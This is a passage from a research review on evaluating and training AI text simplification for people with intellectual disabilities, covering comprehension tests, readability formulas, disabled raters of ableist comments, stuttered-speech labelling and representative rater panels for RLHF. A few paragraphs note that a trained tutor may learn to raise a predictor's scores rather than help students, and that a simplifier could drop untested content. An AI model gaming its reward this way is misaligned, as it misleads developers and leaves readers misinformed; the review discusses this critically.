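Both studies are out of date as evidence of what machines can do. The system was a version of mBART, a language model from 2020. In the later evaluation of capito.ai and GPT-4o, post-editors did save time and one system improved comprehension. But better software does not make ratings a better measure of understanding. If anything, more fluent models make the problem harder, because readers will be less likely to notice what the models leave out.

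### A large test on general readers

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comprehension test, in which Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplified versions or both. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medicine, law and finance. A Gemini model simplified them with instructions to lose as little information as possible, and the researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions.

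Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points. The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text.

Readers also felt more confident and found the task easier in most subjects, including some where accuracy had barely changed. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Säuberli and colleagues found much the same problem with difficulty ratings.

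The Google study can't show whether such texts help people with intellectual disabilities, because it did not report results for them separately. If 1% of the participants had an intellectual disability, that would be about 46 people across six experimental conditions. The actual number was probably lower, since a survey platform with written five-option questions is likely to attract fewer of them. Two-thirds of the participants said they were extremely confident in reading complex English.

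The texts also had a different audience. A simplified passage about the liver still mentions "sinusoidal intrahepatic lymphocytes", with an explanation in brackets. That may be ideal for someone reading about a relative's diagnosis, but it is far from Easy Language. We also can't assume that a gain for general readers carries over to people who need Easy Language. In the German study, the machine's texts were slightly harder than the originals for the control group and, if anything, slightly easier for the target group.

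### Readability formulas and expert rules

A formula is much cheaper than a test with readers. A common one for English is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

*Beyond Readability Metrics* (Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, FAccT 2026) applied this formula and 27 other measures to 33 pairs of documents. Each pair consisted of an original and a plain-language version by one of four US organisations that work on disability or digital rights. The originals averaged grade 14.7 and the plain versions 10.2, but published guidelines set targets between grades 3 and 8. Only ten of the 33 plain versions reached grade 8 or below, and one reached grade 6.

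The researchers also interviewed 11 practitioners at three disability organisations, who said their materials served their communities well. One said that members of a state council on disability had found the summaries helpful. The practitioners put accuracy first and preferred to keep necessary legal terms and define them. An organisation that summarises bills had cut its sentences by about a third, but its texts were still about six grade levels above its own target, partly because they needed legal vocabulary.

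The formula doesn't account for these choices. By my count, the letter about objecting to a decision scores 1.7 without "You must do this in writing" and 1.2 with it. Both scores are at the level of a young child, and they don't show that a reader could lose her case by relying on the incomplete version. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change either score.

However, the interviews don't show that a text at grade 10 is easy enough. Kumar and colleagues did not test readers with disabilities, and people who can't follow a summary are unlikely to write in and say so. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's five fact sheets averaged grade 7.5, so some organisations write about policy at a much lower level. The practitioners may be right about their readers, but a comprehension test would check this better than their impressions or the formula.

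Many of the formulas used in place of comprehension tests were themselves derived from comprehension scores, so their coefficients describe the people who took those tests decades ago. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) checked 20 scoring methods against the eye movements of 638 adults who read original and simplified news. Formulas, commercial systems and large language models were all poor at predicting how much a simplification would ease reading. Simple properties of words, such as how predictable each one is in its context, generally did better. Ease of reading is not the same as understanding, but these results are a further reason to test readers instead of relying on a formula.

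Expert rules need the same kind of check. Säuberli and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Bock and Lange with 28 people with intellectual disabilities. Negation and personal pronouns, which people often assume are too difficult for this group, caused hardly any problems. An expert who always rejects the sentence containing "not" may therefore be applying a rule that doesn't help these readers.

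Experts' knowledge of the subject seems harder to replace. Five practitioners reviewed GPT-4o's simplifications of 12 documents and found undefined technical terms in 92% of the simplifications and inaccuracies in 42%. One simplification replaced a definition of murder with a phrase about "serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". A reader who saw only that simplification could have answered every question about it correctly and still misunderstood the law.

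### Turning comprehension into a training signal

Some developers already train simplification models without preference pairs, but they usually reward properties of the text without testing whether readers understand it. For example, *Right at My Level* (2026) combines rewards for preserving meaning, coherence, and vocabulary, with the vocabulary reward based on the share of content words at or below the learner's level.

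A more direct method would be to give text A to one reader and text B to another, then ask both the same question. If only one answers correctly, the text that reader saw becomes the preferred one in a preference pair, which DPO can use as usual. If both are right or both are wrong, there is no pair.

Such labels would be very noisy. Suppose readers answer correctly 55% of the time with text A and 45% with text B. A's reader alone is right in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases, and B's reader alone in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. The method therefore produces a label about half the time, and 40% of those labels favour the worse text. This is close to the 37% error rate estimated for the target group's clicks in the German preference experiment. Labelling one such pair with 90% reliability would take about 20 readers per version, each answering four questions.

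Comprehension tests are still noisy, and they take more effort from each reader than a click does. But averaging many answers shows a developer which text readers understand better, while averaging many clicks shows only which one they think they understand better. Differences between readers add further noise, but a Rasch model can correct for some of it if each person answers many questions.

Developers could also train a second model to predict readers' answers and use its predictions in place of most of the tests. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) did something similar for mathematics tutoring in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. One model predicted whether a student would answer correctly after each possible tutor reply, and GPT-4o graded the reply's teaching quality. They averaged the two scores, formed a preference pair whenever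 one reply scored more than 0.1 higher than another, and trained a small Llama model on the pairs with DPO.

The predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 0.47 before DPO to 0.65 after it, and teaching quality improved slightly. But the model that predicted the students' answers during training also scored the results, so the tutor may partly have learned to raise that model's predictions rather than to help students understand. No real students took part, and the students in the underlying dialogues were also simulated.

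For simplified text, the combined score might be

score = λ × predicted comprehension + (1 − λ) × faithfulness

Suppose the short version of the objection letter gets 0.9 for comprehension and 0.5 for faithfulness, and the complete version gets 0.8 and 1.0. With λ at 0.5, the complete version scores higher, 0.90 to 0.70. With λ at 0.9, the short version scores higher, 0.86 to 0.82, so the ranking depends on the value of λ, which someone still has to choose.

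Someone also has to write the questions, and if they cover only the four-week deadline, the model can drop the requirement to write without being penalized. A developer would have to base the questions on the original text, hide them from the simplifying model, and change them often enough that it can't learn which details they tend to cover. The predictor also needs answers from the target group, but the 18 target-group readers in Säuberli and colleagues' study produced fewer than 900. Training it on students' answers would again replace the target group's judgement with other people's.

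Measuring reading behaviour would be less work for the reader. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used predicted reading times to guide a language model's choice of words. Their 24 readers, none recruited for a disability, spent less time on the words of texts guided to be easier and tended to rate those texts as less difficult. The effect came mostly from shorter and more familiar words. For people with intellectual disabilities, rewarding a model for shorter reading times could teach it to write texts that they skip, since some of the fastest readers in the tablet study had given up.

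Readers' preferences might still be useful if collected after a test. Liang and colleagues improved their chatbots by showing the simulated customers what they had actually bought before asking for a judgement. A developer could similarly tell readers which of their answers were wrong, show them both texts again, and only then ask which one explains the subject better. Nobody seems to have tried this with simplified text.

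### Dignity, tone and interest

Readers can give the same answers to comprehension questions about two texts that differ considerably in tone. "The office is closed. You must not come" and "The office is closed. Please do not come yet" would probably get the same comprehension score, but the first sounds like a reprimand.

In *Plain Language in Action*, Barrows, Dutil and colleagues at Green Mountain Self-Advocates in Vermont write that people with intellectual disabilities sometimes "feel talked down to, like we are not capable of understanding". They want plain language that doesn't assume complicated information is beyond them. Training a model only on readers' comprehension scores would not discourage a childish tone, and might encourage one if it led to a few more correct answers.

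Interest matters in practice because people at home can put a dull letter aside. Even among study participants, who had agreed to read the texts, some in the target group skipped them. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment rated difficulty and interest separately, and making a text easier or harder hardly changed how interesting they found it. A developer who wants texts that people will finish would therefore need to ask about interest as well.

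Questions about tone and interest have no correct answer, so the reader's own opinion is the evidence. Asking her to choose between two texts can capture some of that opinion, especially if she has already shown that she understands both. The review groups at Green Mountain Self-Advocates also ask "How would you say it?", which lets a reader suggest a sentence that neither text contains.

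## Lived experience as expertise: ableist comments and stuttered speech

A reader may notice a condescending tone that a simplification expert misses. Researchers have studied similar judgements by disabled people, who rated offensive comments about disability, and by people who stutter, who labelled recordings of stuttered speech. In both areas, the people affected have a strong claim to be the experts.

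### Ableist comments

Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, and some of it sounds friendly. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments from earlier research and social media posts in which disabled people had objected to a remark, and added 25 comments that were not ableist. They had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rate up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale of 1 to 10. They also collected ratings from four language models and three toxicity classifiers, the simpler programs that websites use to filter abuse.

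| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Toxicity of other comments | Ableism of ableist comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 |
| OpenAI classifier | 4.03 | 2.21 | |
| Azure classifier | 3.39 | 1.34 | |
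| Perspective classifier | 3.34 | 1.90 | |

Phutane and colleagues emphasise the gap between disabled people's ratings and those of machines. Their text gives the classifiers' average for ableist comments as 2.46, but their table gives 3.34 to 4.03. Either figure is far below the disabled people's 7.07. The four language models came much closer, though all are now old.

The difference between disabled and non-disabled raters is more relevant to who should rate. Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled raters for both toxicity and ableism, and both differences were statistically significant. The two groups gave the other 25 comments almost the same scores, so disabled raters were not just harsher in general. They rated the ableist comments 4.5 points more toxic than the others, compared with 3.6 points for non-disabled raters.

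This fits standpoint epistemology's claim that disadvantaged people notice things others miss, but the effect is fairly small (0.24 for toxicity, where 0.1 usually counts as small and 0.3 as medium). The choice of comments also favoured the disabled raters. The researchers looked for remarks that disabled people had already called offensive, so they would seldom have found one that offends other people but not disabled people.

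Non-disabled raters may have overlooked particular comments, or they may only have given lower scores throughout. In the second case, a developer could add a point to their scores. A correlation between disabled and non-disabled raters' scores would help to distinguish these cases, but Phutane and colleagues report correlations only between disabled people and machines. Those correlations show that similar averages can hide disagreement about which comments are more toxic. Llama's mean toxicity score was nearly the same as disabled people's, but its rank correlation with them on the ableist comments was only 0.475, where 1 would mean that both put the comments in the same order.

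The raters' written explanations are better evidence of expertise than their scores. When one comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light, a disabled rater pointed out that many legally blind people still have some sight, a fact anyone can check. Other judgements depend on how a remark feels to the listener. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

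Disabled raters also took account of context. They gave an ableism score of only 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while Claude gave the comment 6.6. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in four small language models, which often flagged the word "aspie" even when autistic people used it about themselves. Two autistic graduate students labelled sentences for the study's answer key and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers kept only the 283 sentences on which the students fully agreed. This gives the test clear answers, but it leaves out sentences on which autistic people disagree.

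Phutane and colleagues list participants with psychological, mobility, visual and hearing disabilities, autism, and learning disabilities such as dyslexia, but have no category for intellectual disability. Some participants may have had one, though recruiting through an online platform and relying on written questions may have made this less likely. The researchers' examples of explicit abuse include the "r-word", a slur aimed at people with intellectual disabilities, but the study doesn't show how those people would have rated it.

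### Specialized rater pools

Phutane and colleagues did not train a model on either group's scores, but an older and much larger experiment on race and sexuality included that step. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) introduced "specialized rater pools", groups of raters recruited for an identity they share. Three pools of Americans rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites, with five ratings per pool for each comment. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither.

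The differences were small. Control raters had about 4% lower odds of calling a comment toxic than LGBTQ raters, and their odds were statistically indistinguishable from those of African American raters. Compared with African American raters, control raters were less likely to label comments as identity attacks or threats, but slightly more likely to label them as insults.

On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from a specialized pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences must be due to chance. If opinion on a comment is evenly divided between "toxic" and "not toxic", which are two points apart on this scale, the average ratings of two random groups of five people from the same population will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect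 by chance.

Some of the larger disagreements look meaningful. One comment said a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist, and all five control raters called it toxic, while none of the African American raters did. The African American raters presumably took the remark as sarcasm about racism. But this example comes from the 100 or so largest gaps among 25,500 comments, and a selection like that also tends to include gaps that are large by chance.

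Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings. The table gives the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
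| Civil Comments, from news sites | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters did best on the first two tests and worst on the third, while the one trained on African American raters did the reverse. These results don't show who should rate, because the correct answers in these tests did not come from specialized pools. A classifier could therefore score lower for learning what its own pool knew. The German study had the opposite problem, since it tested each model only on its own group's choices.

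Screening may also have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the recruiting company took the highest scorers. To limit this effect, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening test.

### Disabled people in two countries

A pool of disabled raters does not have one viewpoint. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, took 100 of the earlier comments and compared the scores of 130 disabled people in the United States with those of 45 in India. On average, the Indian raters scored the ableist comments about half a point higher. But on some comments that praise or encourage disabled people, they scored far lower:

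| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Calls people with ADHD superheroes who "accomplish things all the time" | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |

These gaps are several times larger than the one-point average gap between disabled and non-disabled people in the first study. But the researchers chose these examples, and each comment received only three to five ratings, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The raters' explanations are more convincing. American raters described the superhero remark and similar praise as controlling or passive-aggressive, while Indian raters mostly saw a sincere attempt to encourage someone. The Americans thought the question about a partner was rude but could apply to anyone, while Indian raters associated it with the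 fear that a partner stays out of pity.

Phutane and Vashistha argue that no single moral framework can determine what counts as offensive everywhere. Yet they describe the Indian raters as "overlooking the infantilizing or dismissive tone" of the friendly comments, which assumes the Americans read them correctly. Later they use the Indian raters' scores as the correct answers when judging language models. If disability gives people expertise about ableism, the Indian raters have that expertise as much as the Americans do.

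The way a comment addresses someone can also affect whether it seems offensive. Hindi has formal and casual ways of saying "you", and the researchers translated each comment into both. Indian raters found "Why don't you get better glasses?" offensive in formal Hindi, but took the casual version as a friend's concern. German also has two forms of "you", so a system that simplifies letters in German has to use one or the other, and its readers may disagree about which is respectful.

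### Labelling stuttered speech

Listeners disagree a great deal about whether a recording contains a stutter. To build the *SEP-28k* dataset, Lea, Mitra and colleagues (2021) cut podcasts, many featuring people who stutter, into about 28,000 three-second clips. At least three annotators, none of them clinicians, labelled each clip after training with written descriptions and audio examples. Lea and colleagues don't say whether any of the annotators stuttered.

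Two researchers who stutter later revised the labels for 2,621 of these clips. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, wanted to test Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which turned out to do significantly worse on speech with sound repetitions. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, compared the new labels with the majority vote of the original annotators:

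| Label | Example or description | Kappa, original annotators | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word repetition | "I made made dinner" | 0.62 | 88 | 55 |
| Interjection | "um", "you know" | 0.57 | 193 | 85 |
| Sound repetition | "pr-pr-prepared" | 0.40 | 119 | 110 |
| Block | A gasp or a stuttered pause | 0.25 | 251 | 67 |
| Prolongation | "Mmmommy" | 0.11 | 288 | 35 |

These are Fleiss' kappas, which measure agreement among more than two raters. A kappa of 0.11 is low. If each annotator hears a prolongation in one clip out of six, then when one annotator hears it, another will hear it in the same clip only about a quarter of the time. Lea and colleagues themselves warned that the labels for blocks were speculative, because clinicians often identify a block by watching the speaker struggle for air.

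Sridhar and Wu changed at least one label on more than 25% of the clips. Each clip has five yes-or-no labels, so only about 10% of the individual labels changed. The low kappas don't fully explain the changes, because Sridhar gave priority to clips on which the original annotators had been unanimous. If his labels are right, the annotators sometimes agreed on a wrong label.

Nearly three-quarters of the changes removed a label, so the researchers who stutter heard less stuttering than the original annotators had. Sridhar thought the annotators had followed rigid rules that made every "um" an interjection and every pause a block. He hears ordinary speech when a speaker draws out an "um" while thinking, and a stutter when the voice is strained.

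This is a plausible account of what the annotators missed, but three people labelled each clip the first time, and only Sridhar did the relabelling. We don't know how often another person who stutters, working independently, would have made the same changes. Until someone measures that, the new labels show that his judgement differed from the annotators', and the case that his labels are better depends on his reasons for the changes.

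Researchers still use the clips, for example in *Multilingual Stutter Event Detection for English, German, and Mandarin Speech* (2026). According to *Detecting Dysfluencies in Stuttering Therapy Using wav2vec 2.0* (2022), one podcast host may appear in up to 46% of the clips. Whoever labels them, a habitual mistake about how she speaks could therefore affect much of what a system learns.

### New guidelines, and the disagreements that remained

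To write better instructions for annotators, Tang and colleagues first interviewed Sridhar and another AI professional who stutters. In workshops, these two and the research team labelled the same recordings separately, compared the results and revised the draft rules. Two speech therapists, one of whom stutters, then tested the rules on 15 minutes of speech. Finally, four people who stutter reviewed labels that others had given to their own recordings.

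The guidelines keep the five original labels but add instructions for telling them apart. Annotators are asked to notice breathing and airflow, and they can give one word several labels. The guidelines also include a warning that editing software can cut off a silent block. Much of this came from the participants' own experience of stuttering. In one recording, a speaker seemed to repeat "how" and stretch the "h". Sridhar labelled it a block because he thought the speaker was running into an obstacle again and again.

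The participants still disagreed after getting better instructions, and they did not divide neatly into people who stutter and therapists. One therapist marked a prolongation in "working" that the other did not hear. Sridhar heard a light block that Wu, who also stutters, could not hear even after replaying the clip. Sridhar used breathing as a clue, but the therapist who stutters advised against giving it much attention, since people may change their breathing to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that avoiding a stutter might itself be stuttering.

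The speakers who reviewed their own recordings also disagreed with the annotators. One said it was reasonable for an annotator to hear repetitions, but she knew from experience that her blocks sound that way. Two others found small events that both sets of labels had missed. These speakers added stuttering labels, whereas Sridhar and Wu had mostly removed them. The recordings were different, but the results suggest that people who stutter don't consistently want either fewer labels or more.

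Tang and colleagues responded by dropping the majority vote. Under the new process, one person labels a recording and others review it in turn, with more experienced reviewers joining when needed. At the time of writing, the reviewers were the therapist who does not stutter and a speaker who does. Another speaker wanted professionals, or at least people familiar with stuttered speech, to do the labelling, not "a random person on the street".

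The speakers also wanted different things from the labels. For voice commands, most cared only that the software understood the words. One woman recalled a job interview in which her stutter was mistaken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record of it to defend herself. So a label can be accurate enough for one use but not for another.

Nobody yet knows whether the guidelines improve speech software. Tang and colleagues relied on interviews and workshops with eight participants. They neither measured whether annotators agree more under the new rules nor trained a system on the new labels. Their participants were also not independent of the earlier work. Sridhar had relabelled Sep-28k and then helped to write the rules, and Wu was an author of both studies. The researchers acknowledge that their participants may have had more money and technical knowledge than most people who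 stutter.

### Raters who can give reasons

The case for lived experience in these studies is strongest when raters explain their judgments. Sridhar could say why a sound was a block, and another person who stutters could give a reason for doubting it. The disabled raters in the first study wrote explanations averaging 35 words. The German readers with intellectual disabilities could only click, so nobody could tell whether a click was a complaint about a childish tone or an accident.

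It is therefore risky to infer from these studies that clicks from people with intellectual disabilities would be equally informative. But the studies suggest asking people to explain their choices, in speech if writing is too hard. A reader who says "I am not a child" tells the developer which fault to fix. She may also be the best judge of that fault, just as a speaker may be the only one who knows whether she meant to pause. However, as with the Indian and American raters, another reader might find the same sentence kind.

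## Representative samples and the weight of small groups

Readers can disagree about whether a sentence is kind, so a developer has to decide how many readers from each group to ask and how much each answer should count. Survey companies usually use a representative sample. They recruit until the sample roughly matches the population in age, gender and education, then give extra weight to answers from any group that is still underrepresented.

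A representative sample corrects some crude imbalances. In one dataset that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male, and the median age was 26. But small groups are still as rare in a representative sample as they are in the population.

### What PRISM found about the choice of raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online platform Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to language models about topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

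For Britain and the United States, Prolific could supply samples that matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Each sample had 300 people, the minimum needed to guarantee a match statistically, but Kirk and colleagues still found some skew when they compared the samples with recent census data. In other countries, they ran 33 national studies, balanced by gender where possible. Overall, PRISM still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all its participants speak English.

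The choice of raters changed the ranking of the models. Compared with the ranking from all participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts are due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group from the American sample, let it pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. All-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else than mixed groups did.

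A group of 100 White participants picked models that suited the whole sample better, on average, than those picked by a representative group of 100, but their choices were worse for non-White participants. White participants may have agreed more with one another, which would make their group's choices less subject to chance. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the White group and missed the worse result for non-White participants.

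No single choice of model could have pleased most people. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four shown.

### Three people in a sample of 300

PRISM's demographic questions covered age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but not disability. We therefore can't tell from the dataset how many raters had an intellectual disability.

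About 1% of people have an intellectual disability, so a random sample of 300 would include three on average. About 5% of such samples would include none, and another 15% would include only one. Matching the sample to the census on age, ethnicity and gender doesn't change this, because a sample can match on all three and still include nobody with an intellectual disability.

Online panels probably underrepresent people with intellectual disabilities. To take part in PRISM, a person had to join Prolific, read a survey in English and type messages to a chatbot, which took 70 minutes on average. If people with intellectual disabilities were a quarter as likely as others to join such a panel, a sample of 300 would include fewer than one of them on average, and 47% of such samples would include none.

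Three raters out of 300 have very little effect on training. Suppose 60% of the other 297 raters prefer Text B, and all three people with intellectual disabilities prefer Text A. Text A's share rises from 40% to 40.6%, and Text B's lead under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 0.41 to 0.38. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the three affect the result only when the others split almost evenly.

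Three people also can't reliably represent their group. If 70% of people with intellectual disabilities prefer Text A, there is more than a one in five chance that at least two of three randomly chosen members will prefer Text B, even if everyone has a firm preference and never misclicks.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Survey researchers deal with this by oversampling, or recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would justify. They can then reweight the answers so that the group counts for as much or as little as they choose.

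Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more on a few people. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here w is each rater's weight, and the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision. Suppose a developer has a census-like sample of 300 and wants the three people with intellectual disabilities to have half the total weight. Each of them gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 297 gets about 0.505. The weights add up to 300 and their squares to about 7,576, so the effective sample size is 300² / 7,576, or about 12.

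Now suppose the developer recruits 100 people with intellectual disabilities and 200 others:

| Sample | Group's share of the say | Weight of each member | Weight of each other rater | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 297 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| 3 + 297 | 10% | 10 | 0.909 | 165 |
| 3 + 297 | 50% | 50 | 0.505 | 12 |
| 100 + 200 | 1% | 0.03 | 1.485 | 204 |
| 100 + 200 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.35 | 241 |
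| 100 + 200 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 267 |

A developer who oversamples the group can give it half the total weight and lose little precision. The same 300 people can also be used to estimate the preferences of both the whole population and people with intellectual disabilities. In the population estimate, the 100 people with intellectual disabilities get very little weight, and the sample is as precise as a random sample of 204 people. Their 100 answers are also enough to estimate the share of the group that prefers a given response to within about ten percentage points.

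These figures assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If the 100 readers were as inconsistent as the target group in the German study, their choices on a pair would provide about as much information as those of 12 or 13 experts. Giving the readers extra weight would also amplify their accidental clicks along with their preferences.

Weighting also assumes that the people who take part resemble those who don't. If a developer finds 100 readers through a training programme, the sample will include only people who attend such programmes. It will probably leave out people who can't read at all, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

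### Drawing a panel by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied quotas and weights to the training itself. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers started with the 1,394 PRISM raters who supplied usable comparisons and looked for panels that resembled American adults.

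They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so if 20% of adults belonged to a category, a panel of 145 needed between 27 and 31 of them. They chose 145 because it was the largest panel that could meet all the quotas.

Many panels of 145 satisfy these rules. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets up a lottery to choose among them. It sets the odds to give the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection, then the second least likely, and so on. Raters with a scarce characteristic have a high chance of selection. If the panel needs four people with a certain characteristic and the pool has only five, each has an 80% chance, compared with an average of about 10%.

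Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" is a single draw, and only its 145 members' choices train the model. The "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection:

loss = sum of (π_i × L_i) / sum of π_i

Here π_i is rater i's chance of selection and L_i is the average DPO loss on that rater's pairs. Because the loss is averaged for each rater, someone who rated 200 answers counts no more than someone who rated 20. In the example above, a rater with an 80% chance would have nearly eight times the average rater's influence.

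They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the version without instruction training. For the test, they used 75 principles for AI behaviour that members of the American public had helped to write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to every question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. The score below is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that a model's answer beat:

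| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.49 |
| All PRISM raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's own representative American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for models with one billion and three billion parameters.

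Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, but their results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The researchers prove that the hard panel's loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the soft panel's loss. The two methods therefore have the same demographic target, yet the hard panel's gain over unweighted training was seven times the soft panel's. Something other than demographic balance must explain most of that difference.

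The hard panel's result may have been luck, since the researchers trained on only one panel. Repetition may also explain it. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with 5,737 pairs trained on each pair about 20 times, while the model with all the data trained on each pair twice. The hard panel still came first when the researchers shortened its training so that the models changed by the same overall amount, but by my calculation its model had still trained on each pair about 12 times. The obvious control would have been a randomly chosen panel of 145, and the researchers report none.

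Even the soft panel's small gain is hard to interpret. Its weights changed the demographic balance and stopped prolific raters from counting more, as they had in the unweighted training. Only 56 of the 145 "American" panel members took part in PRISM's American study, and no human judged the final answers.

PRISM doesn't record disability, so there was no quota for people with intellectual disabilities. If there had been one, keeping their share within 10% of 1% would have required between 1.3 and 1.6 people, which in practice means one or two. Sortition can ensure that a small group is included, but the rest of a representative panel will still outvote it.

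### What public-input exercises changed

The 75 principles came from a 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's own list had 58 principles, and Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) put the overlap between the two lists at about 50%.

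Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and that the model trained on the public's list scored better on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. People who talked to both found them equally helpful and harmless. BBQ includes questions about disability, so the public's rules may have made the model less likely to stereotype disabled people, but that doesn't mean they made its answers easier for disabled people to read.

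OpenAI used public feedback to revise its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, rather than to train a separate model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some and rejected others. All participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them.

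The average of 80% can't show where a small group disagreed. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) made more of the disagreement visible by publishing the criteria that the same participants had rated or written. A score based on the full set of criteria multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one person's rating of 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people.

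A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with one another, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. They also removed criteria that were unclear or said only something like "I like this", which is sensible quality control but would probably remove more of the criteria written by people who find writing difficult. Even before any criteria were removed, more than four-fifths of the prompts would have had no participant with an intellectual disability, because each prompt had only about 17 participants. The researchers used the criteria to compare existing GPT-5 models, not to train a new one.

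### When the answers are too similar

OpenAI deliberately generated answers that reflected different opinions. Most developers instead sample several answers from one or more models. If those answers are similar, even a perfectly chosen group of raters can't express what it wants.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers on screen are secular, a religious rater's click doesn't show her main preference.

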